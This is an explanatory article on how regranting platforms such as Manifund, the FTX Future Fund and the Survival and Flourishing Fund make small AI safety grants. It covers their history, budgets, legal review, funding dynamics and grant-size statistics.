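# How regranting platforms fund AI safety research: small grants, staged releases and public progress updates

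## What regranting is and where the platforms came from

In regranting, a donor delegates a budget to an individual, called a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. Since 2022, several donors have used regranting to fund work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, often through grants of less than $50,000 to independent researchers and new organisations. The main public platform is Manifund, a US charity that publishes its proposals, grants and the comments on them.

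### Who does what

Regranting involves four parties. The donor supplies the money and chooses regrantors. The regrantor looks for projects and decides how much each should get. The platform holds the money, checks each grant and pays it, and the grantee does the work. Under the rules Manifund published at its 2023 launch, the donor can also raise the budget of a regrantor who is doing well, and the regrantor has to write up the reasons for every grant.

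A regrantor recommends how to spend a budget but does not own it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar scheme, paid for by Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the fund's 2025 description of the scheme, calls the budget "just an entry in a spreadsheet". The entry records how far the fund plans to follow that person's suggestions, which are not binding. A regrantor's power therefore depends on the platform usually approving their suggestions.

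Donors fund projects through a charity because of tax law. Manifund's legal entity, Manifold for Charity, is a public charity with 501(c)(3) status, so it can take tax-deductible donations and must spend them on charitable purposes. A donor who paid an independent researcher directly would get no deduction. Some donors give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity, where they take the deduction up front and recommend grants later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays most of its speculation grants this way. Many small projects have no charitable status, so an existing charity receives and pays out money for them, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists a charity named Players Philanthropy Fund as the recipient of $340,000 meant for the Language Model Safety Fund.

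A conventional foundation employs staff to investigate proposals, and a senior officer or a committee approves them. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants in the same field, members score each proposal and the fund supports those with a high enough average. A regrantor decides alone. Manifund's founders argued that one person can decide faster and with less overhead than a committee, and that regrantors' own contacts will lead them to projects that established grantmakers miss. The drawback is that regrantors don't have to persuade anyone else that a grant is worth making. One early commenter on Manifund's launch, who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund, preferred vote averaging and thought that regrantors would do better in teams.

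The argument from personal contacts is also weaker in practice, at least for some regrantors. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor found that only one of his recent grants came from asking his network for recommendations and only one from private knowledge. He still believed in the premise, but guessed that he had met too few people in person that year and that part of a $50,000 budget was too small for the recommendations his contacts might have made.

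### Fast Grants and speculation grants

Regranting platforms combined features of two earlier programmes. The first was Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research. The application form took under 30 minutes to fill in, decisions took 48 hours and the money arrived within a week. Fast Grants received 4,000 applications in its first week.

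The founders later surveyed the recipients. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021) reports that 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The second figure is uncertain, because recipients have reason to please a funder and can't know what other offers they would have received. Some concrete cases support it, though. For example, the Yale team that developed the saliva test SalivaDirect could not get timely money from its own School of Public Health, even though the university had an endowment of over $30 billion. Fast Grants was not regranting, because it did not give individuals budgets to distribute, but Manifund's staff have credited it and the later FTX programme for their own emphasis on moving money quickly.

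Delegated budgets reached AI safety in January 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced on his blog that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charitable organisations as he saw fit (Aaronson 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*). He was one of about 20 volunteers, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls speculators, with about $4 million between them. By February 2025 there were about 40, with about $20 million.

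What sets this scheme apart is the way a budget refills. The fund's main grant round, the S-Process, asks several recommenders to put dollar values on the applicants' work, and software combines the values into a recommendation. A speculator can pay an applicant before that round. The round then judges the grant after the fact, and the speculator's budget changes by this rule:

new budget = old budget − grant + v × (B / V)

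Here v is the value assigned to the grant in the round, measured against the best dollar in the round. V is the sum of those values over all speculation grants, and B is the amount Tallinn sets aside for refilling budgets. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant. The grant is valued at $33,000 in the round, the ratio B/V is 3, and the budget ends at $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If the grant had been valued at only $10,000, with the same ratio, the budget would have shrunk to $180,000. The grantee keeps the money either way, and the fund subtracts the speculation grant from whatever amount is recommended in the main round.

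This allows quick grants while keeping group judgement, because the group later evaluates each speculator's decisions. It also discourages speculators from straying far from the group's views. The fund acknowledges that the best way for speculators to grow their budgets is to make grants that the next S-Process round will rate highly. They may back something else, but they lose future influence if they do.

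### The Future Fund's trial

Manifund's founders credited the FTX Future Fund with pioneering regranting. Aaronson's post came more than five weeks before the Future Fund's launch, so the fund was not quite the first, but nobody had tried regranting on that scale before. The Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its money came mainly from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) described plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion.

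On the same day, 28 February 2022, the fund announced a first cohort of 21 regrantors, with budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend in about six months. In *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program*, leopold and Beckstead (2022) wrote that the fund used regrantors because large funders do not always know of the best opportunities. The fund wanted regrantors to bring in new people and start new projects, and was less likely to approve money for organisations that other funders already supported. It paid regrantors for the quality and volume of their grantmaking and kept their names private. By April the programme had grown to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as low as $100,000.

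In June the FTX Future Fund published a comparison of regranting with its two other ways of making grants, an open call that took applications from anyone for three weeks and grants that its own staff found. The means below are calculated by simple division.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Mean | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | about $185,000 | 60, about $11M |
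| Open call | 69 | about $27M | just under $400,000 | 15, about $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | about $2.9M | 1, about $5M |

Regrantors thus made about four-fifths of the fund's AI grants and supplied a little over half of the money. The staff liked regranting best. Most regrants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, they usually approved recommendations within 72 hours, and granting each dollar took them less than half as much time as it did through the open call. In one example they gave, a regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach. The staff approved his grant in under 24 hours, so he could turn down a law firm's offer that was about to expire.

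The staff were judging their own programme after less than four months, and some of their comparisons are loose. The time saving counts the hours of the fund's employees, and one reader asked whether it also counted those of the regrantors, who were now doing much of the searching and assessing. Another pointed out that three weeks gave people outside the fund's circle very little time to hear of the open call and develop a proposal, so its failure to attract new founders proved little. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

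The staff also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. This agreement is reassuring about the quality of the grants, and it suggests that the regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects.

### What FTX's collapse did to grantees

The Future Fund had planned a systematic review of regranting after the trial ended in October 2022. On 10 November its staff resigned in an open letter that warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

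Some grantees lost money they had been promised, and others did not know whether the bankruptcy estate would demand back money they had already received. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) described researchers at leading universities in both positions, and a Cambridge student who dropped out after a grant fell through. At least 20 university researchers had received grants of more than $100,000 each, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. These figures cover all of the Future Fund's grantmaking, not just regranting.

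Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was and still is the largest funder of AI safety, invited applications from affected grantees whose work fell within its own areas. It gave $753,162 to support individual grantees' career transitions. The estate's lawyers worked through a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, largest first. By 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, according to the court-appointed examiner's findings in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. One charity, Effective Ventures, agreed to return about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. The lawyers judged the smallest grants not worth pursuing, but many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters.

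The US deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, two years after FTX's collapse. Grantees who had signed an agreement to extend the deadline could still face claims. A grantee in New Zealand noted in the comments on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that the limit there was six years.

More than 100 people had been choosing the Future Fund's regrants, but all the money came from one fortune, so every regrant was exposed to the risk that the donor would fail.

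### Manifund and grantmaking.ai

One of the Future Fund's regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a company that runs a play-money prediction market. Manifund grew out of that company. In Manifund's *What happened to impact markets*, co-founder Austin Chen recalled that the charity began as a way for Manifold's traders to donate their winnings. In early 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander asked the team to build a site for an impact market, in which investors fund a project at the start in the hope of sharing a later prize. Manifund launched its regranting programme on the same site later that year.

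Manifund's regranting programme opened with 14 regrantors holding $50,000 to $400,000 each, about $2 million in all. Manifund reversed the Future Fund's policy on secrecy by publishing the names of regrantors and grantees, the amounts granted and the reasons. It did not pay its regrantors. Anyone could add to a regrantor's budget, which in principle avoids dependence on a single donor, though one anonymous person had supplied $1.5 million of the first $2 million. Soon after the launch, Chen said that regrantors were spending more slowly than he had expected, much as the Future Fund had found. Manifund allocated $2 million in 2023 across regranting, impact certificates and an open call, and the programme has continued into 2026.

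A newer site, grantmaking.ai, aims to help donors who struggle to find anything to fund. It is a public database of organisations, researchers and projects working on the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, with reviewers' opinions on the entries. Matt Brooks, a software entrepreneur, leads the project, with funding from an individual donor and advice from Chen. In summer 2026 it opened a $1 million round with Manifund for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. If the round goes well, the team hopes to reach about $1 million a month. It also sees the site partly as a way to train reviewers, who could earn regranting budgets by building a good public record.

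### How large regranting is

In late November 2026, Manifund's home page listed 520 funded projects, $18 million paid to projects and $5.64 million given through regrantors. These totals cover all causes since Manifund started. If the $18 million includes the regrantors' money, regrantors directed a little under a third of it, and most of the rest came from donors who picked projects themselves or from impact markets.

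The best current estimate of total AI safety funding in 2025 is about $550 million, the sum of what the known funders gave. Coefficient Giving gave some $400 million of that, Longview Philanthropy $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million and Manifund about $6 million. The total is rough because Coefficient's figure includes only public grants from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, and because some money is counted twice when other funders make grants through Manifund. By these figures, Manifund handles about 1.1% of the field's money, or between roughly 0.8% and 1.6% if the total is wrong by a third in either direction, and its regrantors handle less than that.

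By number of grants, however, Manifund is close to Coefficient. It made 234 in 2025, and Coefficient published 226. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators, who have a combined budget of $20 million, are probably a larger case of delegated giving than Manifund, although their grants also go to things like mathematics camps. Manifund's share of funding is likely to fall. It gave out around $3 million in the first half of 2026, about the same pace as the year before, while forecasts for the large funders imply a total near $1.8 billion for the year. Several of those forecasts are extrapolated from a few months of giving.

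## How a grant is made, from the regrantor's budget to payment

A grant through Manifund begins when donors and staff decide who should hold a budget, before there is a project to fund. The later steps are a public proposal, offers of money, a signed agreement, a legal review and a bank transfer.

### Choosing regrantors

When Manifund announced its 2025 programme, it compared the regrantor's job to angel investing and hiring. It wanted people with good taste, meaning a record of backing undervalued people and projects early, and the capacity to actively search for grantees, ideally for five hours a month or more. A day job that already produced leads, which investors call deal flow, was an advantage. Manifund also tried to spread its choice of regrantors across places (the Bay Area, Washington, London, China), research topics and competing AI companies. In 2026 it shortened the list to taste,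 deal flow and hustle, and asked for at least one of them.

In 2025 Manifund mostly avoided choosing regrantors who already made grants for a living, because they could fund a good project without its help. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, since Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. In 2026 Manifund said it would welcome grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic who come across projects that are too small or too odd for their employers.

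According to Manifund's review of 2023, its anonymous main donor picked five regrantors with strong credentials and gave them budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund's staff picked another 11 and gave them about $50,000 each, mostly from a general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two of the staff took small budgets to test the site as users. The staff deliberately took more risk than the donor and chose several people with little or no grantmaking experience. In the week after the launch, Manifund received 15 applications to become a regrantor, accepted two and shortlisted four.

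The 11 regrantors with small budgets were more active. They initiated 11 grants and contributed to 41, while the five with large budgets initiated five and contributed to 15. Manifund said this was because well-known experts are busy, and even $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. The exception was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who made nine grants.

### Budgets and top-ups

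The sums have changed from one programme to the next. The 2026 rows below are plans, which depended on how much Manifund could raise.

| Programme | Regrantors | Budget each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chosen by the donor | 5 | up to about $400,000 | $1.4M |
| 2023, chosen by Manifund | 11 | about $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 2025 | 10 at first, later 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.1M |
| 2026, smaller plan | 10–15 | $100,000 to start | $2M |
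| 2026, larger plan | 15 proven, 20 others | $200,000 or $50,000 to start | $5M |

The starting budgets in the larger plan add up to $4 million, leaving about $1 million, presumably for top-ups. Manifund also suggested another way to spend $2 million. It published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom had agreed, and said it would love to give each of them $50,000. That would cost $1.7 million and spread the money much more thinly than the smaller plan in the table.

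Manifund can increase a regrantor's starting budget. Its 2023 *OpenPhil Grant Application* argued for giving more money to regrantors who performed well, because this would reward good grants, give authority to people who had used it well, and quantify their record. That year Manifund raised two regrantors' budgets by $50,000 each and gave Hubinger more money so that he would keep looking for grants to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a formula for such increases, based on how a group later values each grant. Manifund and its donors use their own judgement, and in 2023 they had to decide within months, before most projects had any results. An increase made that early mainly rewards grants that look promising to Manifund.

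Outside donors can also add to a regrantor's budget, but few did in 2023, when individuals who gave through the site nearly always chose specific projects. Joel Becker, the regrantor who wrote *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, saw only one person give to regrantors' budgets, and most of that money went to his.

Budgets that expire can distort the timing of grants. Late in 2023, much of the large regrantors' money seemed likely to go unspent. Then, in the last weeks of the year, three of them recommended grants that added up to more money than Manifund had. Manifund turned down two grants it would normally have approved and apologised to the applicants for raising false hopes. The staff doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December, and concluded that the regrantors could have made these grants, or better ones, earlier.

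The 2025 money went out more steadily. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of every regrant, lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. Quarterly totals ranged from about $260,000 to $580,000, with no surge at the end. But three people made over 60% of the grants: Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, made 38; Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, made 30; and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made 22. Three of the ten regrantors announced in April 2025 do not appear in the record for that period.

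### People who fund their own budgets

Since 2026, people with at least $50,000 to give away have been able to put their own money into Manifund and regrant it. Manifund had employees of AI companies particularly in mind. Many of its best regrantors had worked at such companies, and Manifund wrote that they had previously had taste but no ready money. The AI researcher Leo Gao was the first to try the option, running his own programme of small grants. By the time Manifund published *Find funding fast* (2026), he had made ten $10,000 grants, mostly for technical AI safety.

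A self-funded regrantor decides alone and spends their own money. Manifund mostly provides legal and administrative help. Most donor-advised funds pay only established charities, so a researcher without charitable status would first have to find a fiscal sponsor. Manifund acts as the sponsor, gets the agreement signed and transfers the money. Scott Alexander, who organised the ACX Grants programme, found paying people so unpleasant in his first round that he had Manifund handle payments in later ones.

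Manifund also lets these donors lend to companies or invest in them, which few donor-advised funds allow. Through Manifund, Jueyan Zhang of the AI safety fund AISTOF has invested $400,000 in the company Equistamp and lent the same amount to the research lab Ink & Switch. If the loan is repaid or the company is sold, the money usually returns to the regrantor's Manifund account to fund something else.

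### The proposal and its minimum

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's site. Manifund asks applicants to describe the project and set a deadline, a minimum funding figure and a funding goal. It pays nothing unless offers reach the minimum by the deadline. The goal is the most the project could use. A regrantor can also write the proposal on a grantee's behalf, but ordinary donors can only support proposals already on the site.

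Many grants start before the proposal is posted. In 2023 applicants posted 150 projects, and about 40 individual donors gave $95,000 to them, but regrantors generally preferred to spend their budgets on projects they had initiated themselves. Becker guessed that regrantors had first come across most of the funded projects outside the site. A later example is Forethought, which researches how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda asked it to apply and then gave it $200,000. In cases like this, the regrantor has probably at least roughly decided before the public sees the proposal.

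The minimum makes each proposal an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a shared project and pay only if the pledges reach a threshold. Suppose a researcher sets a minimum of $20,000. One regrantor offers $12,000 and another offers $6,000, for a total of $18,000. If someone offers another $2,000 before the deadline, the researcher gets $20,000. Otherwise, Manifund pays nothing and both regrantors keep their money.

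The minimum protects people who offer money early. Without it, the first regrantor could spend $12,000 on a project that can't be done for less than $20,000. It also gives the last donor a lot of leverage, since adding the final $2,000 releases the full $20,000.

### Why donors still wait for one another

An assurance contract leaves open which donor should pay. Suppose two donors could each supply the missing $2,000, and each values the project at $5,000 of their own giving. A donor who pays comes out $3,000 ahead, while one who waits for the other to pay comes out $5,000 ahead, because the project happens and they keep their $2,000 to give elsewhere. If both wait, the project fails and neither gains anything.

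Suppose also that they decide at the same time, without talking, and that money above the minimum adds nothing. Paying is then worth $3,000 for certain. Waiting is worth $5,000 times the chance that the other donor pays. The two options are equally good when that chance is 60%, so in equilibrium each donor waits 40% of the time, and the project fails 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. For n donors in the same position, the chance of failure is

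(c / v)^(n / (n − 1))

where c is the missing sum and v is what the project is worth to each donor. With ten donors it rises to about 36%. Having more potential donors makes things worse here, because each has more reason to expect that someone else will pay.

Real donors can do better than this because they can see the offers so far and have time to talk, but they have other reasons to wait. An offer ties up money even if the project never reaches its minimum. Chen's public profile on Manifund has shown a balance of $4,609.74, of which $3,200 was committed to pending offers. A donor who waits can also read what other people think of the project first.

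Becker called this problem "funder-chicken", and sometimes made a small early grant to show other funders that his interest was real. One commenter on his post thought larger budgets would help, since regrantors could then fully fund a project instead of putting in $1,000 or $2,000 and hoping others would follow. An early offer from someone with expertise sometimes brings in other funders. Hubinger put $100,000 into the first proposal from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training, and his endorsement persuaded two other regrantors to add money.

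One theoretical remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if the project misses its threshold. Pledging can then be better than waiting even when failure is likely. Manifund listed this in 2023 as something it wanted to try and by 2026 counted it among its experiments, but its ordinary proposals don't offer a bonus. Applicants can reduce the risk of missing the threshold by setting a low minimum, but donors then have less assurance that the project will get enough money to be worth doing.

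### The agreement and the charity's review

The grantee signs the agreement before Manifold for Charity, Manifund's legal entity, has decided whether to make the grant. Clause 1.5 of Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, in a July 2026 copy, reads, "The Charity has not yet decided to give this grant." According to the charity, a regrantor or donor first recommends the grant, the grantee then signs the agreement, and the charity then reviews the application. It may decide not to send the money if the project does not fit its mission.

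The clause probably exists because of tax law. A donor can deduct a gift to a US charity only if the charity controls how the money is spent, and a binding offer from a regrantor would remove that control. A grantee who has signed the agreement and has enough offers on the project page therefore still has no promise of payment. Someone who needs the money to leave a job is safer waiting for the charity's approval before resigning.

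In its review, the charity checks that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission and values. The legal check includes the limits on political activity for US charities. Public benefit usually means scientific research or public reports on important topics. Most grants are for forecasting or reducing existential risk. The staff look more closely at projects in which the regrantor is involved, and generally don't let regrantors pay their own salaries.

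Manifund does not normally reassess a project's quality after the regrantor has done so. Under its rules as they stood in March 2025, it could veto a grant for any reason but expected "to often defer" to its regrantors. Another copy of the rules says "strongly defer". Manifund's review of 2023 describes two refusals, both for lack of money. An overspent programme is therefore a bigger risk to a grantee than Manifund's opinion of the research. Under clause 5.2 of the agreement, the grant is a maximum rather than a guaranteed sum, and Manifund pays it only as far as it has funds available.

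### Payment, fees and speed

Once the charity approves a grant, the money appears in the grantee's account on Manifund's site, and the grantee asks to withdraw it to a bank. Some money stays in those accounts for a while. By the end of 2023, Manifund had sent $2.06 million to projects, but users had withdrawn only $1.62 million. The rush of grants late in the year probably explains part of the gap.

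Manifund charges donors, not grantees. In 2025 it asked large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs, so a donor putting $100,000 into regrantors' budgets would pay $105,000. In 2026 it asked donors to the programme in general for 5%. The grantee pays for bank transfers and currency conversion, and may owe income tax on the grant. Manifund does not increase a grant to cover the tax.

Speed is one of Manifund's main selling points. At its 2023 launch, Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and grantee. In 2025 it said that, when needed, it could get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation. The 2025 figure is for urgent cases, not an average, and it excludes the time a researcher spends looking for a regrantor and any wait for other donors to help meet the project's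 funding minimum.

Nobody seems to have published independent figures for how long payments take, so the evidence is anecdotal. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez asked for money because the projects he was mentoring had run short of computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a regrantor, put in $200,000 a couple of days later. A grantee who replied to Becker's post said that Manifund had paid promptly, while other funders had taken as long as nine months to pay after promising a grant. The first case shows how fast a regrantor can decide and the second is about payment, but neither shows the total time from application to payment. People who were happy with Manifund are also more likely to comment under a post that praises it.

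The speed of regranting helps with expenses that can't wait, such as computing power or travel to a conference. Manifund also recommends two other funders for speed, AISTOF and the Rapid Grants of the training organisation BlueDot.

### The case for letting one person decide

The main argument for delegation is that regrantors know things about people that other funders don't. Becker made one grant based on such knowledge. In 2023 he learned that Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was unsure whether even to ask for the desk and the access to AI models he needed for his research. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of work, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A funder that waits for applications might never have heard of him. Personal knowledge also helped Hubinger, who had mentored the founder of Timaeus, and Adam Gleave, who paid a former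 student to write introductory material on a branch of learning theory.

Finding projects like these can matter more than judging applications well. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) illustrates this with a simple calculation, in which a grantmaker's bar is the value per dollar of the weakest project they would fund. If they find a new project worth ten times the bar and move $1 million to it from a project at the bar, they add $9 million of value. If they save a $1 million project worth 1.5 times the bar from rejection, they add $500,000. Regrantors would therefore be worth having even if they were mediocre at judging borderline applications, as long as they sometimes found a project that nobody else would have funded.

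Private knowledge runs out quickly, though. In the comments on his post, Becker said he had hit strongly diminishing returns at about $10,000. He had known from the first day that he wanted to fund Long, but after that, giving Becker money was a bet on his taste rather than his private knowledge. He also pointed out that over 30% of Manifund's money had gone to three recipients (MATS, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the Long-Term Future Fund) that he didn't think especially benefited from regranting.

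Some later grants to well-known organisations have a different justification. In the 2025 programme, four regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Two of them gave as their reason that the usual funders wouldn't pay for it, rather than that those funders hadn't heard of it. Both disclosed a connection to Lightcone, and one worked for an organisation that was running new projects with it, so they probably knew it better than most donors did. The refusals are still a reason to have independent budgets, but only if the established funders were wrong to refuse.

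Manifund has made a bolder claim, that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". This is plausible because a professional with a large budget funds the best projects first, so the last $100,000 goes to the weakest ones that still seem worth funding. A newcomer who is worse at grantmaking on average can still do better with a small budget by putting all of it into the one or two best projects they know.

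For the claim to hold, the newcomer's favourite project must be one that the professional would not have funded anyway, because otherwise the new money just frees up the professional's. The newcomer must also be able to tell a good project from one that only looks good. Manifund supports the claim with a list of successful early grants, but a list of successes can't show how many people's first $100,000 would do as well.

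If the claim is right, successful regrantors' later grants should be weaker, which is also a reason not to give them much more money. Becker expected each regrantor's returns to diminish faster than a central fund's, because one person comes across fewer projects. Someone from Manifund replied that most of the regrantors with $50,000 could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well, and that the programme could always grow by adding people. Becker agreed that he could allocate about $1 million himself, and had already passed up more than $200,000 of larger grants he would have liked to make, but he was somewhat sceptical that others could do the same.

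### The case against

Regrantors do this in their spare time. Becker estimated that a process like his should take 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85, to make eight grants worth about $51,000 in total and look into some others, or about seven hours per grant. He spent longer because he enjoyed it. A regrantor who worked only the five hours a month that Manifund asks for would have had 75 hours over the 15 months of the 2025 programme. If Kidd worked at that rate, each of his 38 grants got about two hours. That would be enough to assess a $500 travel grant, but not to look carefully at a new organisation.

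Manifund argues that experts are too valuable in their own jobs to become full-time grantmakers, and that they hear about good projects through those jobs. Committees don't necessarily give grants more attention either. The Long-Term Future Fund decides by vote, but *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* was written by a guest manager who also worked there part-time. On a committee, though, other members can catch what one part-time member misses.

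Regrantors' reliance on their own contacts also affects who gets funded. A commenter on the 2023 launch said that none of the regrantors seemed to come from Africa or Latin America and few from Asia, and argued that people with overlapping networks would find the same projects. A regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. Manifund agreed that its first cohort was heavily weighted towards the US and the Bay Area, and asked people elsewhere to apply.

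Manifund has made some progress since then. In 2023 Becker and another regrantor, Renan Araujo, set up small scholarships for people from China or with experience of living there, and in 2025 Manifund made geographic coverage one of its criteria for choosing regrantors. But it put only one of the 34 regrantors on its 2026 list in the category for people with unusual networks, a student on leave to work at an AI safety organisation. The same few people can also decide for several funders. For example, three Manifund regrantors were the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai's $1 million round. The open call partly helps because anyone can post a project, but applicants still need a regrantor or donor to notice them.

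When any one of many funders can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a project is funded. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, affects even careful and well-informed regrantors. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of 13 regrantors independently has a 10% chance of missing this and funding it. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. If funding required a majority of the 13, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

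With the same numbers, regranting does better when a project is good but hard to recognise as good. If each regrantor has only a 10% chance of seeing its merits, the project still has a 75% chance of finding a backer, but almost no chance of winning a majority. This is why Manifund says that solo decisions encourage speculative grants. In practice the gap is smaller, because regrantors know each other, read the same comments and sometimes defer to one another. If they all made the same judgements, both systems would fund the project 10% of the time.

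Which system is better therefore depends on what happens when a grant goes wrong. If a project fails, the donor loses only the grant money, and an occasional big success justifies a few failures. But if a project spreads dangerous knowledge or turns policymakers against AI safety, the damage can be far larger than the grant, even when budgets are small. The charity could veto such a project, but its staff usually defer to the regrantor, so they would have to recognise the danger themselves and then overrule an expert.

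One compromise is to let individuals make small grants but require more agreement for large ones. When a commenter suggested teams in 2023, Chen leaned towards moving fast on grants under about $20,000 and thought it made sense for several people to score grants above some level, perhaps $100,000. Regrantors have since made grants above that level on their own. In April 2026 Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, to keep it going until it found other funding. No other regrantor contributed, although Becker wrote that his view of the group was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

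## How large the grants are and what they pay for

Most regrants are small, but large ones account for most of the money. In July 2026, Manifund's public list included 331 regrants made to 201 projects since 2023. They totaled $5.1 million, or about $15,400 per regrant. The 146 regrants in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026 averaged about $13,600, compared with roughly $17,000 for earlier ones.

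### The size of a typical grant

A few large grants pull that average up. The median grant in the 2025 cycle was only about $6,500, and the money was spread like this:

| Size of regrant | Grants | Share of grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 54 | 37% | $93,000 | 5% |
| $5,000 to $9,999 | 28 | 19% | $164,000 | 8% |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | 54 | 37% | $881,000 | 44% |
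| $50,000 or more | 10 | 7% | $845,000 | 43% |

These figures are approximate because the list rounds amounts above $1,000 to the nearest thousand. Some of the 18 grants listed at $5,000 may have been slightly smaller, so the share under $5,000 is between 37% and 49%. Grants under $10,000 made up 56% of the total number and 13% of the money.

Each entry on the list is one regrantor's contribution, which may be only part of what a project received. For example, a pilot study on reducing the need for sleep received $500, $500, $100 and $50 from four regrantors. With all contributions counted, the 88 projects in the cycle received a mean of about $22,500 and a median of about $7,500.

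The five projects that received the most took about $865,000, or 44% of the money:

- Forethought, the research group on the arrival of superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors.
- Lyptus Research, the new group in Sydney, got $150,000 from Joel Becker, in two grants.
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, got $135,000 from four regrantors.
- Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers in more than 26 countries, got $115,000 from four regrantors, almost all of it from the AI researcher Richard Ngo.
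- A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI got $100,000 from two regrantors.

In its 2025 announcement, Manifund told regrantors that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". Local grants were those within the regrantor's own network that other funders didn't already know about. Most grants in the cycle were small, but three of the five largest recipients (Forethought, Lightcone and Apart) were established organisations, and together they received 31% of the money. The number of grants therefore overstates how much of the budget went to individuals and small projects.

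Regrantors also divide their money very differently. Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen made 68 of the 146 grants with only 15% of the money. Kidd's grants averaged about $5,600 and Chen's about $3,100, while Becker's 11 grants averaged about $32,000. The typical size of a regrant could therefore change a lot if Manifund chose different regrantors.

Some grants are unrelated to AI safety. Chen gave $400 to a campaign against killing male chicks, $1,000 to a festival called vibecamp and $5,000 to a project on eligibility for organ donation. Another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave $20,000 to a YouTube channel about progress studies and $8,000 for videos on free speech in the UK. Judging by their titles, nine projects are clearly outside the field. Together they received about $38,000, or 2% of the money, so leaving them out would barely change the figures above.

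### What the money pays for

The examples below show how much grant size varies with purpose. All except the compute (computing power) grant come from Manifund's 2025 cycle, and the amounts combine contributions from different regrantors.

| Use | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conference travel | A student presenting research at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $900 |
| Compute | Credits for running tests on AI models, from BlueDot | a few hundred dollars |
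| A few months' salary | Work on the testing software Inspect | $20,000 |
| Career change | Three months moving into AI safety research and software engineering | $32,000 |
| Software maintenance | Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for AI models | $50,000 |
| Events | A workshop on how vision models work internally | $2,000 |
| Media | The feature film | $100,000 |
| Established organisations | Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 |

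Travel is the cheapest use of the grants. The eight grants for attending or presenting at conferences, all made by Kidd, totalled about $10,500. One paid $502 towards a trip from China to ControlConf, a conference on keeping control of AI systems. A small grant is the right size for costs like these because the grantee only needs a ticket.

No title in the 2025 cycle mentions compute, though it is probably one item in the budgets of many research projects. Programmes for beginners pay for it more visibly. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, reports that most of its first 77 grants went on compute and credits for AI models. The recipients were testing models, training small ones or repeating published safety research, and typically needed a few hundred dollars. Larger experiments cost far more. Ethan Perez received $200,000 in 2023, when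 his projects ran short of compute, which is as much as the largest single grant in the 2025 cycle.

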